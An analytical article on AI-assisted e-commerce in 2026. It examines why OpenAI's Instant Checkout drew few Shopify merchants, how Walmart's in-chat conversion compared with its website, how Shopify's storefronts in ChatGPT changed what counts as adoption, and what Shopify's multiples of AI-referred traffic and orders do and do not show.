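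The calculation only holds if people are as willing to continue in a chat window as on a shop's website. If one in four drops out at each of the two steps, because they don't trust the chat with their money or want to see the shop first, only 56 in 100 finish, and the shorter route loses sales. Forrester considers something like this a real danger, describing completing an order as "actually emotional" and warning that a seller can easily lose a customer's patience, trust and attention before the end. Defenders of in-chat payment therefore have to show that the unease came from the faults of one checkout and would fade with a better one.

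They have some evidence for the faults. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer listed for Modern Retail what Instant Checkout would need before it was "ready for prime time":

- real-time inventory tracking
- coupons and promotions
- collection of customer data
- links to the retailer's loyalty program and to store pickup

Modern Retail concluded that the feature never reached that point. The executive named the gaps five months before OpenAI gave up on the feature, so the list can't be an excuse made up afterwards.

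Walmart is perhaps the best example for this side, because it still wanted to sell in ChatGPT after disappointing sales through Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of the work, called the feature "a very temporary moment in time" at an investor conference on March 4, according to Retail Insight Network. Shopifreaks reported that Walmart thought the first version "rudimentary" and planned to bring its shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT with a full cart and checkout. But Walmart wanted to run that checkout itself, with its own accounts and payments, so its example supports buying inside ChatGPT more than it supports a single checkout run by OpenAI for everyone.

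OpenAI and the card companies have since focused on agents that pay. In June, Visa agreed to connect its payment network to ChatGPT, which would in principle let agents buy from any of the more than 175 million places that take its cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* called this OpenAI's second attempt at commerce, with Visa handling the hard part, payments and fraud, and noted that there was no launch date, price or product yet. Users would be able to set spending caps, limit which merchants an agent could use and decide when it needed approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Marco Mahrus, OpenAI's head of partnerships and commerce, told Axios that agents would play "an increasingly important role" in tasks that involve money. The headline of Ortutay and Sweet's *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for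 AI agents to shop* (2026) went further, describing Visa as in favor of purchases without human approval.

ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, is more cautious. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This saves typing and clicking, but the shopper still has to stop and decide. OpenAI expects people eventually to set limits by amount, category or period and let the agent make the purchases. That would remove almost all the friction, but shoppers would have to trust the agent much more than Instant Checkout required.

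Wallet also partly addresses the merchants' complaint, since they keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and OpenAI takes no cut for now. Some large companies don't want agents as customers at all. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its site and that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets.

Blaming a crude first version is a testable explanation only if someone says what would count against it. Otherwise, the same excuse could be made for a crude second version. Walmart's app is a reasonable test because it has the linked accounts and loyalty benefits that Instant Checkout lacked. If people won't buy there either, missing features were probably not the main problem.

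### "Agentic discovery"

Paul Drecksler, founder and editor of the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, refused to call the March arrangement agentic commerce and instead called it "agentic discovery" with an "embedded checkout experience". ChatGPT helps a person find the product, which is then sold in the ordinary way.

Drecksler thought the new arrangement was better than Instant Checkout because it gives merchants more control over how people shop with them and benefits shoppers too. In January, Drecksler had described Shopify as "turning the entire Internet into its marketplace" by gathering merchants from every platform into one catalog. Drecksler still greatly admired the strategy in the March newsletter.

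Forrester was less enthusiastic, and argued that if people pay on merchants' websites, ChatGPT is "just a referral, as search engines always have been". In March it surveyed adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use "answer engines", its name for ChatGPT and similar services. Completing a purchase was what they did least there, while asking general questions and researching products were the most common uses. Few shops could sell in a chat at the time, so the survey can't show what people would do with better tools. Forrester advised merchants to work on being found by AI assistants, to spend little until the channel had proven value, and to keep control of the checkout, along with its data and profit margin.

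Forrester and Shopify agree almost completely on that last piece of advice. Both want the merchant to keep the checkout, but they disagree about how much is new.

The term "agentic" isn't worth a long argument. Shopify can fairly use it in the loose sense common in the trade. By Forrester's stricter standard, the storefronts aren't agentic, but neither was Instant Checkout, so the payment form ChatGPT lost in March wasn't an agentic feature.

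Drecksler's distinction is still useful because it helps merchants choose what to compare ChatGPT with. An owner who thinks of it as a new kind of checkout will ask how many people pay there. If it is a source of visitors, the owner can sensibly judge it by the same figures as search engines.

OpenAI would object that a link from ChatGPT differs from a link in search results. By the time the woman in Oregon taps the pannier, she has explained what she needs and compared it with other bags. OpenAI tells merchants that such shoppers are "closer to making a decision". The skeptics can accept this without changing their position much, because the link is still a referral, however good, and merchants can measure its quality.

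Finkelstein challenged them more directly on the third-quarter call. "AI is no longer just a discovery channel," he told investors, because shoppers had begun to try delegated purchases through personal agents. Digital Commerce 360 added that the volumes remained small. For 2026, "agentic discovery" is the more accurate description of most of what happens between ChatGPT and Shopify's merchants. That may change, and Forrester itself thought it was too soon to say what buying inside these services would look like in the long run.

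### What the evidence could settle

Shopify, OpenAI and their critics disagree partly about who should own the customer relationship, which data can't settle, but four of their disagreements are about facts.

It is unclear why so few Shopify merchants ever sold through Instant Checkout. Missing features and a slow rollout may be to blame, but if shoppers simply didn't want to pay in the chat, the case for offering checkout there is much weaker. The growth in AI-driven traffic is also hard to interpret. Shopify cites it as a sign that the channel matters, but a small number can multiply many times and still be small. Shopify and OpenAI both maintain that shoppers who come from an assistant are worth more to a merchant than those who come from a search engine, which is also uncertain. And if agents take over the checkout form as well as the search, it is unclear whether the merchant, Shopify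 or the company that runs the agent will control the link to the customer.

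## Why so few Shopify merchants sold through Instant Checkout

On March 3, 2026, the week OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, Harley Finkelstein told investors at a Morgan Stanley technology conference that "about a dozen" merchants were using Shopify's agentic commerce technology. OpenAI had promised more than a million. Finkelstein's figure soon became the standard evidence that Instant Checkout had failed. It is poor evidence that merchants didn't want the feature or that shoppers wouldn't buy through it, though writers have used it to argue both.

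### What Finkelstein counted

Reporters quoted only a few of Finkelstein's words about the dozen merchants and paraphrased the rest differently. In *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened*, Sagan (2026) described the merchants as already using Shopify's technology for selling through AI assistants. Retail Systems reported that they were selling through AI tools including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Search Engine Land wrote that only a dozen were "using AI tools", which can't be literally true, because merchants also use Sidekick, Shopify's own AI assistant for running a shop.

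Later articles changed the figure's meaning further. Morton's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT” Just Months After Instant Checkout* attributed it to "Shopify insiders" and applied it to merchants who had built the connections needed for in-chat orders. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* reported it as a total of about 12 merchants going live in ChatGPT "during the entire testing period". Finkelstein had given a rough number for one point in time, probably covering several assistants.

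About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the count was closer to 30 "and climbing", which is hard to reconcile with the later figure. If 30 merchants were live in ChatGPT in early February, the March count should have been higher, since it also included Gemini and Copilot, but it was less than half as large.

Finkelstein may have been using an old figure or describing how the program began. Quartr's *Shopify (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) slightly supports the second reading, because it describes the dozen merchants as "initial adoption", with thousands and then millions to follow within a year or two. But this is a summary rather than a transcript, so we can't be sure from it what Finkelstein meant.

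Out of a million merchants, 12 is about one in 83,000 and 30 is about one in 33,000, so the difference hardly matters for most purposes. It matters more for judging whether the pilot was still growing in February or had stalled. Neither figure measures sales, since a merchant could be live in ChatGPT for months and sell nothing there. Sagan noted in April that Shopify still hadn't said outright how much business AI chatbots were bringing in.

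### Who could get in

Finkelstein blamed the AI companies. Shopify, he said, was "waiting for the agentic applications to continue opening the doors."

The record of the previous six months mostly supports him, since no merchant could simply switch Instant Checkout on. When OpenAI announced it, a Shopify merchant who wanted it could only register interest on a signup page, according to Value Added Resource's *Agentic Commerce Race Is On* (2025). Glossier and Skims were among the first to test it, in November. Companies outside Shopify could start building their own connection using OpenAI's open standard, but Modern Retail (2025) reported that they then had to apply before they could sell in ChatGPT.

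Shopify's chief financial officer also told the March 3 conference that thousands more merchants would be live on AI applications within weeks, according to Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity To Increase E-Commerce's Total*. Shopify would be unlikely to promise that if it were struggling to find willing merchants. News of the withdrawal broke two days later, so either Shopify didn't know what OpenAI was about to do or it already had the new arrangement in mind.

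What happened on March 24 supports Finkelstein's explanation, though he had an interest in blaming somebody else. Once payment in the chat was gone, Shopify could add millions of merchants at once. Their products had been ready, but the checkout and its 4% fee had kept them out.

Rationing is an incomplete explanation, however, because Finkelstein didn't say why OpenAI would limit merchants' access. OpenAI earned money on each sale and had publicly promised a million merchants "soon", so it had good reasons to let more of them in.

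### Stock, tax and fraud

The most plausible reason is that the checkout wasn't ready for more shops. Morton, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI was unprepared to keep stock levels synchronized, detect fraud and comply with rules on privacy, payments and sales tax. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* adds that bringing merchants on board was difficult. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies* cites a CNBC report that the feature didn't always show real-time information about items.

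Out-of-date information does more damage when shoppers check out in the chat than when they follow a link to the shop's site. Suppose the bag shop in Vermont sells its last yellow pannier at the counter, but ChatGPT still lists it. A shopper who follows a link sees "sold out" on the product page and picks the green one. In Instant Checkout, she would confirm her address and card before the shop's system declined the order.

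Forrester's analysts called stock management "disastrously absent from the plan". ChatGPT and its rivals usually had data only on what was for sale on a merchant's website, which they copied from the site or received in a data feed. Merchants had no good way to set stock aside for the new channel or keep products out of it. Some assistants therefore showed sold-out items, and others offered exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell there.

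Fraud checks had a similar problem. They often rely partly on how the buyer behaved on the shop's site, and an Instant Checkout buyer had never been there.

The claim about tax is weaker. EcomCrew states that OpenAI never built a system to collect and pay state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales were tiny. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and even if true, it would be weak evidence of low sales. Under the published design, the merchant calculated the tax, so OpenAI might not have needed such a system however much people bought.

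Morton's account is also wrong about who had to do the technical work for Shopify's merchants. The merchants had nothing to build, because Shopify and OpenAI ran the connection. If technical work held things up, the merchants were waiting for those two companies to do it.

Etsy's US sellers were in Instant Checkout from the first day, with millions of items, possibly because Etsy is one marketplace with one checkout. Shopify's merchants run separate stores, each with its own shipping rates, discount codes and tax settings, so a checkout that handles Etsy's rules may still get many of theirs wrong. Neither company has explained the difference, so this is an inference from how the two businesses work.

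Technical problems fit the count of a dozen merchants well, and they would explain why OpenAI let in so few. But most of the evidence for them is secondhand. OpenAI admitted only to a lack of "flexibility", and The Information, which broke the story, called the reasons for the change "unclear".

### Did merchants want it?

Some large retailers had doubts about customer data and missing features. An Etsy spokesperson said Instant Checkout mainly let the company see a transaction once the purchase was complete, whereas an app could provide data from earlier in the shopper's search (Mishra, 2026, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*).

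None of this explains why only a dozen merchants, by Finkelstein's count, sold through Instant Checkout. That number doesn't show whether merchants wanted the feature unless we also know how many had the chance to use it. Twelve would be a high uptake if Shopify had invited 15 merchants, but a tiny one if it had invited 100,000. Neither Shopify nor OpenAI has published how many merchants were invited, how many declined or how many put their names on the signup page.

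Retailers, however, seem to have wanted Instant Checkout early on. Mishra, summarizing CNBC, writes that they at first moved quickly to support it. Glossier and Skims took part even though they had their own well-known stores and less need than most for a new place to sell.

Merchants' enthusiasm may well have faded later. Several people involved with Instant Checkout told Modern Retail and other outlets that it didn't drive sales, and that merchants had decided to leave discovery to ChatGPT and handle the rest themselves. If merchants lost interest because they saw few sales, their reluctance was partly a result of shoppers not buying through Instant Checkout.

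### Walmart's trial

Walmart provides the best evidence of what shoppers did, which a count of merchants can't measure. It began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout in November 2025.

Purchases completed inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of those where the shopper clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Goodwin's *Walmart: ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than website*. Most articles word this as "three times lower". Walmart's Daniel Danker, who gave the result in an interview with Wired, called the ChatGPT checkout experience "unsatisfying". PPC Land dates Wired's report to March 18, 2026, and nearly every later article citing the figure traces back to that report.

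Danker's account is much better evidence than a dozen merchants in a pilot, because it comes from a large retailer, on the record, about a trial that ran for months. But he gave only a ratio, without the two rates behind it or the number of orders, and the ratio is harder to interpret than it looks.

One difficulty with Walmart's comparison is that the two conversion rates may have different denominators. Suppose ChatGPT shows a tub of protein powder to 1,000 people. If it offers a link, 100 of them might click and 6 might buy, or 6% of visitors. If it offers a "Buy" button instead, 20 might buy, or 2% of the people who saw it. The conversion rate in the chat is a third of the rate through the link, even though the chat produces more than three times as many orders. Danker was probably making a fairer comparison, because Walmart would be unlikely to abandon a feature that tripled its orders,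 but nobody outside the company can check without the underlying counts.

The trial also wasn't a controlled experiment, at least as Danker described it. Danker told investors that Walmart has half a billion items across its stores and marketplace, so the 200,000 on sale in the chat were about one in 2,500. If those products were harder to sell than the rest, part of the gap came from the products, not the checkout. The shoppers may have differed too, since someone who clicks through to Walmart is probably keener to buy than someone who has only seen a product in an answer.

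Shopifreaks put Instant Checkout's "buy button conversion rate" at less than 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. That is in line with Danker's ratio, but neither OpenAI nor Walmart has confirmed it, and it isn't clear whether the rate is a share of the people who saw the button or of those who pressed it.

### Five boxes

Danker's explanation was that people don't like to buy one thing at a time. He told Wired that Walmart's customers feared they would receive "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one," and that they didn't want to check out a single item when they already had others in their Walmart cart.

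His remarks to investors two weeks earlier make this plausible. In Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), Danker says that people who use the search box in Walmart's app are mostly doing a weekly grocery shop, adding items to the cart over several days, and that the top items are bananas, bread, milk and eggs. In ChatGPT, the two products shoppers bought most from Walmart were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker guessed that many of these purchases began with a health question, perhaps from someone who had just started taking a weight-loss drug.

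A shopper buying protein powder through ChatGPT may already have half a week's groceries in their Walmart cart. On Walmart's website, the protein powder would have been added to that order. Instant Checkout couldn't access the cart, so the protein powder became a separate order with its own delivery.

Danker was also promoting a replacement, the Sparky assistant, which would have access to the customer's existing cart. Blaming the missing cart suited Walmart's plans, so he wasn't a neutral judge, though his explanation could still be right.

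It applies less well to Shopify's merchants. The woman in Oregon wants one pannier in one box, and she has no half-filled cart at a bag shop in Vermont. Walmart's website is also unusually easy for its regular customers to buy from, because their address and card are already on file. A first-time customer of a small shop often has to enter both. For these two reasons, the website's advantage over the chat might be smaller for a small shop than it was for Walmart, and Danker's ratio may not apply to a small shop.

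### Etsy and the others

Separate boxes don't seem to be the whole problem, because Etsy didn't see a large volume of sales from Instant Checkout either, a spokesperson told Modern Retail. Etsy's sellers ship their own goods, so a customer who buys from five of them expects five parcels wherever she pays. The company wasn't very surprised, because ChatGPT was still a new place to shop for many people. Etsy also valued the visitors that ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its site.

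Etsy reported its sales volume but not its conversion rate, and the volume may have been low because few shoppers came. Digital Commerce 360 reported that AI channels accounted for under 1% of Etsy's visits in the last quarter of 2025. Even if those shoppers had been as willing to buy in the chat as on the site, they would have bought little by Etsy's standards.

Still, a lack of products can't explain why so few people bought from Etsy in ChatGPT. Shoppers could choose from millions of Etsy items from the start, and ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users, according to Fortune (2025). It might explain the low sales of the dozen Shopify merchants, since people may have bought little because there was little to buy, and OpenAI may have admitted few merchants because people weren't buying.

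Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders began directly with AI agents. This is weak evidence about Instant Checkout, because Instacart's ChatGPT app sent people to Instacart's own website to pay. The Information reported more direct evidence that people researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there. That fits what Walmart and Etsy found, but it came from one anonymous source and included no numbers.

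The evidence that shoppers were reluctant to use Instant Checkout is fairly good, but the reason is less clear. It sold one item at a time and did not use the shopper's cart or loyalty account, so a version with those features might have done better. On the day OpenAI announced its new approach, Gap said it would let people buy its clothes inside Gemini, which Axios called an early test of whether shoppers' habits would change. This is a fairer test than Instant Checkout was, because Google had just added multi-item baskets and loyalty account linking to its shopping tools. If Gap's customers still prefer to pay on its website, that would suggest the missing features were a minor cause.

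Restricted access is the only explanation that Finkelstein's figure of a dozen merchants directly supports, and technical trouble is the most likely reason for the restriction. Weak sales at Walmart and Etsy may have persuaded OpenAI to give up on the checkout instead of fixing it, but they can't explain why a Shopify merchant who had signed up in September was still waiting in March.

### What "adoption" means since March 24

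Three weeks after Finkelstein's remark, the number of Shopify merchants selling in ChatGPT had apparently risen from a dozen to millions. According to Quartr, Shopify had expected this to take a year or two.

Shopify had changed the default in those three weeks, but merchants and shoppers had not changed their minds. The dozen merchants in the pilot had agreed to take part and could sell inside the conversation. The millions were in the new channel unless they opted out, and their customers paid on the merchants' own stores. Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) reasonably compares the dozen with Shopify's "millions of merchants" to show how small the pilot was. The same comparison can't show growth, because the two numbers count different things.

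"Adoption" can now refer to any of three numbers:

| | Instant Checkout, early March 2026 | Agentic Storefronts in ChatGPT, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants enrolled | About 12 to 30 from Shopify, all in a pilot | Millions, by default |
| Merchants who had made a sale | No public figure | No public figure |
| Shoppers who had bought | No public total; weak results at Walmart and Etsy | No public figure |

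Only the top row changed visibly in March, and it is the weakest evidence of whether the channel works. The Vermont bag shop would be one of the millions of shops counted there even if its owner had missed Shopify's email, never opened the settings page and never had a visitor from ChatGPT. The motorcycle parts store, whose visits from ChatGPT fell almost to zero in July, would be counted too.

Enrollment doesn't show what merchants want, either, because an owner who keeps the default setting may like the channel or may not know it exists. The number who switch ChatGPT off would be more informative, since that takes a decision. But many owners who dislike the idea will never get around to it. Adoption would be better measured by how many merchants received at least one order from ChatGPT each month, and how many orders a typical merchant received. Shopify can count both because it records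 the source of each order.

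## What the eightfold rise in AI-driven traffic measures

Shopify publishes growth rates for AI traffic and orders but not totals. On the May 5 earnings call, Harley Finkelstein told investors that "AI-driven traffic to Shopify stores has grown 8x year over year" and that orders from AI-powered searches had increased nearly 13x, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Both figures compare the first quarter of 2026 with the first quarter of 2025.

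Marketing Brew reported the eightfold rise alongside the "about a dozen" merchants of the Instant Checkout period. Both figures can be true because any Shopify shop could get visitors from links in ChatGPT answers, even though only a few merchants could sell through the new AI tools.

"Grown 8x" could mean eight times as many visits or, read strictly, nine times as many. Shopify's later wording suggests eight. AI-referred sessions grew by 197% in the second quarter, to just under three times the earlier number, and Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, described them as "up 3x", according to Search Engine Land's *Shopify: AI referrals up 197%, but organic search still leads traffic*. If "8x" is used the same way, for every 100 visits from AI assistants in early 2025, Shopify's stores had about 800 a year later.

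### Which visits count

Shopify defined the measure six days after the call in *AI-referred shoppers convert better and spend more* (2026), a post by Kyle Risley, whose team at Shopify analyzes traffic to merchants' stores. Risley counts sessions that begin with a click in ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, Grok or a similar tool, and reports that they grew "more than 8x".

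The figure covers all these assistants together, and Shopify hasn't broken it down, so ChatGPT's own growth could have been well above or below eightfold. For example, if ChatGPT's visits had grown sixfold since early 2025, from 80 to 480, and the other assistants' visits had grown from 20 to 320, the total would still have grown eightfold, from 100 to 800. To learn about ChatGPT in particular, a merchant has to look at the store's own reports.

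The definition also counts visits rather than people. If the woman in Oregon opens three Shopify bag shops from one ChatGPT conversation, she adds three sessions to the total and perhaps one order. An assistant that starts showing more products per answer could raise the traffic figure without attracting new users.

The measure also misses much AI use. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, are the most widely used AI search product in the world, according to Risley, but standard analytics software classifies visits from them as organic search. A shopper who reads about the pannier in ChatGPT and then types the shop's name into Google also arrives as a search visitor. A purchase completed inside Copilot involves no visit. Risley concludes that AI almost certainly plays some part in a larger share of commerce than referrals can show, which seems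 right.

Shopify cites growth in organic search as evidence that AI isn't replacing search, but some of those organic visits began with an AI Overview, and nobody outside Google can easily tell how many.

Advertising in ChatGPT, which opened to Shopify merchants in September, also complicates the traffic figures. Unless Shopify excludes clicks on ads, its more recent figures combine paid visits with unpaid visits from ChatGPT's recommendations.

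### Eight days out of ninety

On the May call, Finkelstein gave the eightfold figure just after promoting Shopify's connections to ChatGPT, Copilot and Google and calling the early signals from AI channels "really compelling". Listeners could have concluded that the new ChatGPT storefronts had caused the growth.

The ChatGPT storefronts can't have produced much of the eightfold rise. They went live on March 24, so at most eight of the quarter's 90 days could reflect them, and even that assumes every shop appeared on the first day. If Shopify's stores had received one AI visit a day in the first quarter of 2025, they would have had 90 in all, and eight times that is 720. If the rate had stayed at one a day until March 24, 2026, the first 82 days of the quarter would have brought 82 visits. The other 638 would have had to come in the last eight days, which means a sudden jump from one visit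 a day to about 80.

It is much more likely that visits had been growing for a year because more people were asking assistants about products and following the links to shops. ChatGPT had offered those links since before Instant Checkout.

Salesforce, whose software also runs online shops, found that traffic from AI chats to commerce sites worldwide grew by 150% to 428% year over year in every quarter it measured, reaching 2.5 to 5.3 times the level of a year earlier. Shopify's first-quarter figure is higher, but the two companies measured different shops and perhaps different months, so the difference may have nothing to do with Shopify's technology. If shops on other software also saw their AI traffic multiply, a feature available through Shopify can't be the main reason for the growth.

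The storefronts may still have increased traffic from April onward. Shopify could test this using shops that ship only within Canada, which never qualified. Their visits from ChatGPT show roughly what would have happened without the storefronts. Suppose that between February and May these visits rose from 100 to 130, while visits from ChatGPT to similar shops that ship to the United States rose from 100 to 150. The storefronts could then plausibly explain the extra 20, though shopping habits in the two countries may also have diverged. Shopify has the data for this comparison but has not published one.

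### Eight times how many?

The larger problem is that Shopify has never disclosed the level of AI traffic from which it measures the increase. Its results announcement for the quarter reports GMV of over $100 billion and doesn't mention AI traffic. When it reported results again in November, it described the base for AI orders as small but did not quantify it, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026).

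Finkelstein's eightfold figure is consistent with AI assistants bringing in either a very small or a large share of shops' visits. Suppose a group of shops had 100,000 visits in the first quarter of 2025, and 100 of them, or 0.1%, came from AI assistants. If the shops had the same number of visits a year later and 800 came from AI, the share would have risen eightfold to 0.8%. If the share had started at 2%, the same eightfold rise would have taken it to 16%, making AI one of the shops' main sources of customers.

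Shopify's own growth complicates this calculation. Its GMV rose by about a third over the same year, partly because more businesses joined. If total visits had also risen by a third, 800 AI visits would be 0.6% of them, not 0.8%, and the share would have grown sixfold. Risley's figure for organic search, a rise of roughly 5%, is "same-store", meaning it excludes shops that weren't on Shopify a year earlier. Risley does not describe the AI figure that way. If it includes new shops, the two rates aren't quite comparable, but no plausible correction would bring eightfold growth close to 5%.

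Shopify's published figures imply that AI tools sent less than a third of visits to its stores in the second quarter. Search accounted for roughly a third of all visits, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (2026), and organic search sent more visits than all the AI tools Shopify tracks put together. AI's actual share is probably far lower. Parakhin described organic search as growing "on a much bigger base", and Risley advised merchants to track AI traffic separately even if the volume was still small. For comparison, AI's share of Etsy's traffic was under 1% in late 2025.

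Organic search may even have added more visits to merchants' stores than all the AI assistants did, despite growing far more slowly. In the second quarter, AI visits rose by 197% from a year earlier and organic visits by 12%. If AI had sent 100 visits a year earlier and organic search 2,000, AI would have gained 197 and organic search 240. Organic search gained more if it started out more than about 16 times as large as AI, in which case it would still be more than about six times as large after the year's growth. Shopify hasn't said whether organic search is that large.

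Some headlines overstated AI's effect. PYMNTS's *Shopify’s AI Traffic Triples as Shoppers Skip the Search Bar* itself reported that search visits had risen 1.3 times in two years and still made up about a third of traffic, so shoppers were not skipping the search bar in large numbers. Retail TouchPoints' headline credits AI with Shopify's revenue growth, but the article quotes Jeff Hoffmeister, the chief financial officer, describing any faster growth from the "agentic era" as "upside to our underlying growth story", meaning a possible addition to the growth Shopify already had.

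Risley responds to the complaint about size by arguing that the growth in AI orders resembles the early stages of mobile and social shopping, which also began small and grew quickly, so merchants who wait for large numbers will be late. Risley may be right, but gives no growth rates for mobile or social shopping and picks two channels that succeeded. Almost any channel that starts near zero grows by large multiples at first, including those that later stall, so merchants can't tell from an early multiple of 8 or 13 whether AI shopping will keep growing.

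### Smaller multiples after March

The growth multiples fell sharply after the first quarter. On the August call, Finkelstein said AI traffic and orders had each tripled year over year. Digital Commerce 360 reported that traffic was up 2.6 times and orders 3.3 times in the third quarter.

| Quarter of 2026, against the same quarter of 2025 | AI-driven traffic | Orders from AI | Order growth divided by traffic growth |
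|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8x | Nearly 13x | About 1.6 |
| Second | About 3x (up 197%) | About 3x | About 1.0 |
| Third | 2.6x | 3.3x | About 1.3 |

EcomCrew cautioned its readers about the drop in order growth from nearly 13x to roughly 3x. It's tempting to read the table as a boom that ended in the spring, but each multiple has a different denominator. AI traffic was itself growing fast during 2025, so each quarter of 2026 faced a harder comparison than the one before. In the following example the multiples are Shopify's and the visits are hypothetical index numbers:

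| Quarter | AI visits in 2025 (hypothetical) | Multiple | AI visits in 2026 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 8x | 800 |
| Second | 300 | 3x | 900 |
| Third | 400 | 2.6x | 1,040 |

Visits rise in every quarter of 2026 while the multiple falls from 8 to 2.6.

However, this depends on how quickly visits grew in 2025. If the index for the second quarter of 2025 had been 200 instead of 300, tripling it would have produced only 600, and AI visits would have fallen by a quarter since the winter. For visits to hold steady between the first and second quarters of 2026, they must have grown about 2.7-fold between the same quarters of 2025. Orders must have grown about 4.3-fold, and both are steep rises for three months.

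In November 2025, Shopify reported that AI traffic was up 7x and AI orders 11x since January, according to TechCrunch's *Shopify says AI traffic is up 7x since January*. These older figures are useful as a rough check, but they don't belong in the table because they measure growth within a single year, while Finkelstein's figures for 2026 compare a whole quarter with the same quarter a year before.

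Traffic may have grown much more over the winter than a comparison of 7x and 8x suggests, because the first is a multiple of January 2025 and the second is a multiple of the first-quarter average. Suppose the index of monthly visits was 100 in January 2025, 150 in February and 200 in March. Seven times January is 700 a month, and eight times the quarter's average of 150 is 1,200 a month. Traffic would then have grown by about 71% between the two reports, although 8 is only 14% more than 7.

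The November figures show how fast the base was rising. If traffic had climbed at an even pace from January to October 2025 and reached seven times its starting level, it would have roughly doubled each quarter. Orders, which reached 11 times their starting level, would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 each quarter. Both rates are below the 2025 growth needed for AI visits and orders to have held steady between winter and spring of 2026. Either growth in 2025 was concentrated in the spring, or AI visits and orders dipped in the second quarter of 2026, or Shopify changed how it counts. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

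AI traffic was probably higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first. At the same even pace of growth, traffic in the third quarter of 2025 would have been about 3.7 times that of the first quarter. It needed to be only about 3.1 times for visits in the third quarter of 2026 to match those in the first quarter of 2026. Orders also exceed their threshold. But this is a rough estimate from two series that Shopify may have measured differently.

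### More orders for each visit

The last column of Shopify's growth figures shows how orders per visit changed over the year. For example, if 100 AI visits led to 2 orders in early 2025, the reported growth of 8x in visits and 13x in orders would mean 800 visits and 26 orders in early 2026. Orders per 100 visits would have risen from 2 to 3.25, or to about 1.6 times the earlier rate. The 2% starting rate is hypothetical, but the ratio would be the same for any starting rate.

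In the second quarter the ratio was about 1, so an AI visit was roughly as likely to lead to an order as it had been a year earlier. Visitors from AI may already have become better customers by the spring of 2025 and stayed that way. In the third quarter the ratio was about 1.3, so orders per visit were rising again.

These ratios are approximate because Shopify rounds its figures. Dividing "nearly 13x" by "more than 8x" gives at most 1.6. Orders that "roughly tripled" might have grown anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 times, so the second-quarter ratio could be between 0.9 and 1.1.

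A ratio above 1 also has more than one possible cause. Assistants may have become better at matching people with products, or shoppers may have grown more used to buying what an assistant suggests. But Shopify has defined the orders behind its growth figures less carefully than the sessions. If its AI orders include purchases completed inside an assistant such as Copilot, as the Admin's sales totals do, those purchases could account for some of the rise.

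The comparison is also only with AI visitors a year earlier. It doesn't show whether AI visitors buy more than visitors from search, which separate evidence addresses. The conversion rate for AI visitors could be 1.6 times what it was a year earlier and still be lower than the rate for search visitors.

### The Black Friday weekend

The most recent figures cover Black Friday to Cyber Monday, November 27 to 30, 2026. AI channels sent Shopify's stores 5.8 times as many visits and 6.6 times as many orders as over the same weekend in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *Shopify：2026年黑五网一大促商家销售额181亿美元 同比增长24%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Shopify's regulatory filing. Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026), based on a Shopify Japan announcement, gives the same multiples.

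In English, BetaKit's *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (2026) mistakenly printed the growth figures as percentages, with AI visits up 5.8% and "agentic shopping" up 6.6%. The error reverses the meaning, because merchants' total sales rose 24% that weekend and a 6.6% rise in AI orders would have been slower growth than that.

Dividing 6.6 by 5.8 gives about 1.1, so orders per visit rose only slightly, and nearly all the growth in orders came from additional visits.

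It's less clear why traffic growth was 5.8x over the weekend when it had been only 2.6x in the third quarter. Growth may really have sped up, since Shopify connected more assistants during the summer and its merchants could advertise in ChatGPT from September. But a holiday weekend is an unusual sample. If few people thought of asking an assistant for bargains in November 2025, the base for those four days would have been unusually low, and the multiple would be high even if growth in ordinary weeks hadn't changed. Shopify's figure for the whole fourth quarter will be a better guide to whether growth sped up.

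On the morning of Black Friday, Finkelstein said that sales through AI agents in Shopify's own shopping app, Shop, were up about 3.3 times, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). This matches the third-quarter multiple for AI orders, but it covers only the Shop app and only part of one day. Finkelstein called the day "the first real Black Friday where Agentic is playing a real role", and Shopify's shares rose by more than 6%. Ehsan notes that the company gave no dollar figure.

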